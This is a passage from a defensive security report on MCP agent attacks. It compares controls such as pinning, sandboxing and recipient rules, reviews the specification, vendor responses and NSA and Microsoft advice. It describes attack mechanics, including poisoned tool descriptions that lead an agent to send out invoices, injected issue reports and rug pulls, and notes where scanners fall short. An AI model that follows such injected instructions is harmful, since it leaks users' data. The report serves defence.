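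**Registry vetting and rug pulls.** A registry reviews what a publisher submits, but a rug pull changes the server after that review. Reviewing every update would catch some harmful packages, but it would miss changes to a remote server, which its operator can make without submitting anything.

**Server separation and shadowing.** Separation means giving each server its own model context. MCP already separates the connections, but Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that hostile tool descriptions bypass that separation because the model carries out the attack for the malicious server.

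**Sandboxing and tool poisoning.** A sandbox around the calculator can't keep its hostile description out of the model's context. But if the calculator runs locally without network access, it can't send out a contract passed to it. The sandbox doesn't help against shadowing, where the stolen data leaves through the mail server.

OAuth consent screens don't stop text injected through tool results, but narrow permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent whose login covers only one public repository can't leak a private one. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends starting with minimal permissions and adding more when an operation needs them. Under the same guidance, however, clients request every permission the server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones it needs.

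With a strict policy, **information-flow control** prevents an untrusted tool result from triggering a consequential action. No attack succeeded in the tests of two such systems, FIDES and CaMeL, when their checks were on. The tool result can still contain false information. The defence is rated only "limits" against tool poisoning because both systems assume that tool definitions are trustworthy.

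### One control at a time

Suppose the developer in the example deployment reaches the mailbox through another company's proxy, which makes all seven attacks possible, and then applies only one control. Only the OAuth rules stop the proxy attack, so the table leaves it out.

| Control | Who applies it | What still works for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scan tool definitions | Developer or host | Hostile wording that the scanner misses, hostile code, the issue report |
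| Pin definitions, packages and launch commands | Host | A calculator that was hostile from the start, the issue report |
| Give each server its own context | Maker of the host | Hostile code in the calculator, or an injected email that needs only the mail server |
| Vet the calculator | Registry | Changes made after the review, the issue report |
| Run the calculator without access to files or the network | Developer or host | A redirected email, the issue report |
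| Follow the OAuth rules | Host, proxy and login service | Hostile text from any source, hostile code |
| Add a runtime guard | Maker of the host or a security team | Text that the guard misjudges, hostile code |
| Ask before each call | Host and developer | Calls approved in haste, hostile code in an approved server |
| Choose a resistant model | Developer, from what AI companies offer | The occasional attack that succeeds, hostile code |
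| Label data and restrict where it can go | Maker of the host, with labels from servers | A poisoned definition labelled as trusted, or a server that passes on data it was allowed to receive |

Scanning, pinning, vetting and sandboxing don't stop the issue report attack, because they examine or confine servers and the server that reads the issue isn't malicious. These controls are more useful against hostile code, which gets past most controls that work on text because it can open the documents folder without the model.

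The developer can apply few of these controls alone. Most depend on the maker of the host, and the model's resistance to injection depends on the model provider. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no provider guarantees this resistance by contract, and that an update could change a model's behaviour without warning.

### A small set that covers most attacks

Four controls would cover most of the table without data labels or a second model:

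1. The host pins the full definitions, packages and launch commands of the developer's servers.
2. The calculator runs in a sandbox without files or network access.
3. The developer connects only the servers and tools that a task needs, and starts a new session before the agent reads a stranger's text.
4. The host sends mail only to addresses that the developer has typed.

The developer can also avoid the proxy attack by using the mail provider's own server, as in the original example, instead of a proxy.

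For the working-hours errand, the agent would have only the issue reader, the calculator and the mail server's sending tool. If the calculator's description contained an instruction to fetch a contract, the agent would have no tool to do it. If the description or the issue report gave a different recipient, the host would refuse to send the email. A change to the calculator would trigger a review, and any hostile code inside it would have no documents to read.

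Some attacks would still work. The report could list 400 hours instead of 40, or lead the model to put a malicious link in the email to the colleague. A counterfeit mail server, like the postmark-mcp package, could add a blind copy after the host's check. Some tasks, such as checking a customer's complaint against a contract, need both private documents and a stranger's text. For these tasks, the recipient rule would still apply, but the third control would offer little protection.

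The sandbox takes some effort to set up and very little afterwards, while pinning takes continuing effort. If the developer's four servers changed as often as those that Ameur and colleagues studied, one question per update would mean at most about three reviews a month, which is manageable if someone reads the changes.

The third and fourth controls are more inconvenient. A new session loses the earlier conversation, and the developer must decide in advance which tools a task needs. The recipient rule blocks useful requests such as "reply to everyone who reported this bug", unless the developer types in the addresses. Not all hosts offer pinning or a recipient rule. Disconnecting unneeded servers is the best place to start, because it doesn't depend on detecting hostile text.

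### Where each attack could be stopped first

*MCP-DPT* classifies 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that should stop them. It assigns each attack a first layer of defence, the earliest point where prevention is feasible, and a fallback layer that contains the damage if the first fails.

| First layer of defence | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 13 | Credential theft |
| Client software | 11 | The flaw in mcp-remote |
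| Model | 9 | Prompt injection |
| Server | 6 | Weak server authentication |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | Tool poisoning |
| Transport, meaning the network connection | 4 | Interception of messages |

One layer of defence isn't enough against a rug pull, in which a tool's behaviour changes after approval. Registry checks and the initial approval cover only the tool as it is at that point, so the host has to contain any later change while the agent is running.

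Treating the registry as the first layer of defence against tool poisoning is questionable, because a remote server can send its tool definitions straight to a host without appearing in any registry. The host is a more reliable first layer, since every definition has to pass through it to reach the model.

*MCP-DPT* compares the 49 attacks with 13 defences, including MCP-Scan, MCP-Guard and MindGuard. Eleven of the 13 cover tool poisoning, but none covers even half of the host attacks, and most cover no transport attacks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers tend to build defences where tools are easiest to inspect, even if another layer has more power to stop the attack.

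They also describe the supply chain as poorly defended, but their results are inconsistent on this. One passage lists the registry among the best-protected layers. That rating is mainly due to one product, ToolHive, which their two tables score very differently. The evidence for a gap in host and transport defences is therefore stronger than the evidence for one in the supply chain.

"Covered" means only that a defence could detect, block or constrain an attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged this from each product's design, without testing it. For example, they count MCP-Scan as covering tool poisoning, but in the test by Zhao and colleagues it apparently missed most servers with poisoned tool metadata. They also credit it with pinning, which its developers have since removed. Eleven overlapping defences against tool poisoning may therefore protect a user less than a reader would expect.

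### What the protocol requires

In the MCP specification, words such as "must" and "should" have their formal meaning only in capitals. MUST marks a binding rule, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason. The specification's overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case. The page on tools says only that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. A host that runs every tool without asking can therefore still comply with the formal rules.

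| Attack | Binding rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Hosts treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Hosts show users which tools the model can use |
| Tool shadowing | None | Hosts distinguish tools that share a name |
| Rug pull | Servers do not vary their tool list between connections | Servers announce changes |
| Supply-chain compromise | Hosts with one-click installation show the full launch command | Hosts run local servers in a sandbox |
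| Tool-result injection | Servers sanitise their outputs | Hosts validate results before the model reads them |
| Confused deputy | Proxies obtain consent for each client, and servers reject tokens issued for other services | Login services identify themselves in their responses |
| Exfiltration | None aimed at tool calls | Hosts show a call's arguments before sending it |

The binding rules are strongest against confused-deputy attacks, where software can check an identifier or an address exactly. The security guidance covers OAuth in detail but has no section on tool poisoning, tool shadowing, rug pulls or tool-result injection.

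Several of the other binding rules apply to the wrong party. The Model Context Protocol page on tools requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but a hostile server will ignore this. An honest server that fetches bug reports can't fully comply either, because it can't identify which sentences a model might treat as instructions. The rule on tool lists also allows a server to change its tool definitions over time, so a rug pull that reaches all users at once would not break the rule.

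The July 2026 version of the protocol moved critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. For example, it removed sessions, so each server that stores data between calls now has to check who owns the handle to that data.

### Five reports, all rejected

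Shaikh and Montaruli tested who would accept responsibility by reporting their findings. They sent five reports to four organisations, covering the official MCP software kit and three agent frameworks. All four organisations rejected them:

| Project | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit | Rug pulls | Hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls |
| LangChain | No check on the authenticity of tool data | The library is supposed to pass on information unchanged |
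| LangChain | Input checks skipped for MCP tools | The software works as intended |
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | Tool schemas that change | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| Haystack, from deepset | Tool poisoning | Users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

LangChain first replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This is reasonable for checks that depend on meaning, since a library that removed suspicious sentences could break legitimate tools. It is a weaker answer to the second report, because comparing a call's arguments with the tool's schema is mechanical and the library already has the schema.

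Microsoft and deepset both assume that the user has good reason to trust the server. That may be true of a company's own server, but not of a calculator server from a public registry. An attacker can also take over a server after the user has vetted it. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the maintainers of each layer pass responsibility to the next and none accept it. Five reports are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and none concerned a finished host such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, where the software kit's maintainers expect the checking to happen. The reports do show that developers who build on these projects shouldn't assume the framework checks tool definitions for them. Shaikh and Montaruli found no limit on description length, no comparison of old and new versions, and no setting for a list of approved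 descriptions in the code of the 11 frameworks they examined.

Frameworks have little performance reason to leave out all of these defences. They could pin tool definitions and run a simple scan without a language model. They request the tool list at most once per session, so these checks would add very little delay.

### What the NSA and Microsoft advise

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) noted in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that general frameworks for managing AI risk did not yet cover MCP's threats in detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Microsoft have since published more specific advice.

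The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) tells organisations to go beyond the protocol's own suggestions. It concludes that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Its main recommendations are:

- Choose servers that someone still maintains, and keep an inventory of every server and version in use.
- Separate tools that handle public data from tools that handle sensitive data.
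- Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only specified addresses and methods.
- Run tools in sandboxes with the fewest permissions they need.
- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time.
- Treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a review.
- Log all tool calls, and scan the network for servers that nobody approved.

This list covers much of the table, including attacks that don't involve a model. Its largest gap is rug pulls. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities without the user's approval, but its recommendations don't include pinning or renewed approval. The NSA also advises caution with security proxies built for MCP because they are still at an early stage.

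Microsoft (2026) deals with rug pulls more directly. Its June guidance describes a finance team that adds an outside server for checking suppliers' bank details, which the head of the service approves without a separate security review. A later update leaves the tool's name and summary unchanged but adds hidden instructions to its description. When an analyst then asks about a supplier, the analyst gets a normal answer, but the agent also collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server with the request.

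Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's own instructions. It advises companies to allow only approved servers, turn off "Allow all" and enable only the tools an agent needs. It also advises them to block sensitive data in outgoing calls and require human approval for high-impact actions. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a separate guide to tool poisoning, adds an internal registry of approved versions and a firewall that lets servers reach only approved destinations.

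Most of this is good advice, although the June guidance also promotes Microsoft's own products at almost every step. In that guidance, Microsoft warns companies that a server they approved can turn hostile, but in its reply about AutoGen, it treats control of a server as outside AutoGen's responsibility. The two positions are compatible only if the company using AutoGen carries out the review, and a small team may not know that it has to.

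### Should the host or the protocol do the checking?

The best argument for leaving checks to hosts is that only the host knows what the user asked for, which servers are connected and what the model has already read. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations similarly argues that risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. The calculator's description can do little harm in a session without private data, but much more when the file and mail servers are connected.

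Different hosts also need different rules. A bank may want to block every unapproved server, while a hobbyist may accept more risk for convenience. A standard also cannot force a hostile server to behave honestly.

The argument for requiring these checks in the protocol is that most hosts haven't added them on their own. Huang and colleagues found no checks on tool definitions in five of seven hosts, and point out that the specification doesn't require any. Ameur and colleagues could determine how six products handled a schema change, and none of them asked for approval again. Users can't easily find this out before they choose a host. A binding rule would give users and the companies that buy these products a minimum standard to test against.

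Some checks also need a format that servers and hosts share. Microsoft and GitHub had to put their security labels in a general metadata field because MCP has no standard labels. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in spring 2026, according to MCP's list of proposals under discussion.

Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to support pinning. Pinning is a strong candidate for a mandatory rule, because the host can do it without trusting the server. They also propose a field that marks text as description or instruction. This field would help less, because a hostile server could label its instructions as description.

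Even binding rules don't guarantee compliance. The security guidance requires OAuth proxies to show users the redirect address, but the counts from Zhou and colleagues imply that at least 34 of the 81 proxies they tested did not show it. New rules would have little effect without public tests of compliance.

The protocol could reasonably require checks that software can make without judging what a text means, such as asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes. Hosts would still decide which combinations of data and actions are too risky. The official software kits could include pinning by default, so that host developers wouldn't each have to build it.

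Organisations that can't wait for either can put the checks in a gateway between their hosts and servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, describes one that intercepts tool calls, scans responses and detects changed schemas. A gateway can protect many different hosts, but someone has to run it and keep its rules up to date, so it suits a company better than an individual developer.
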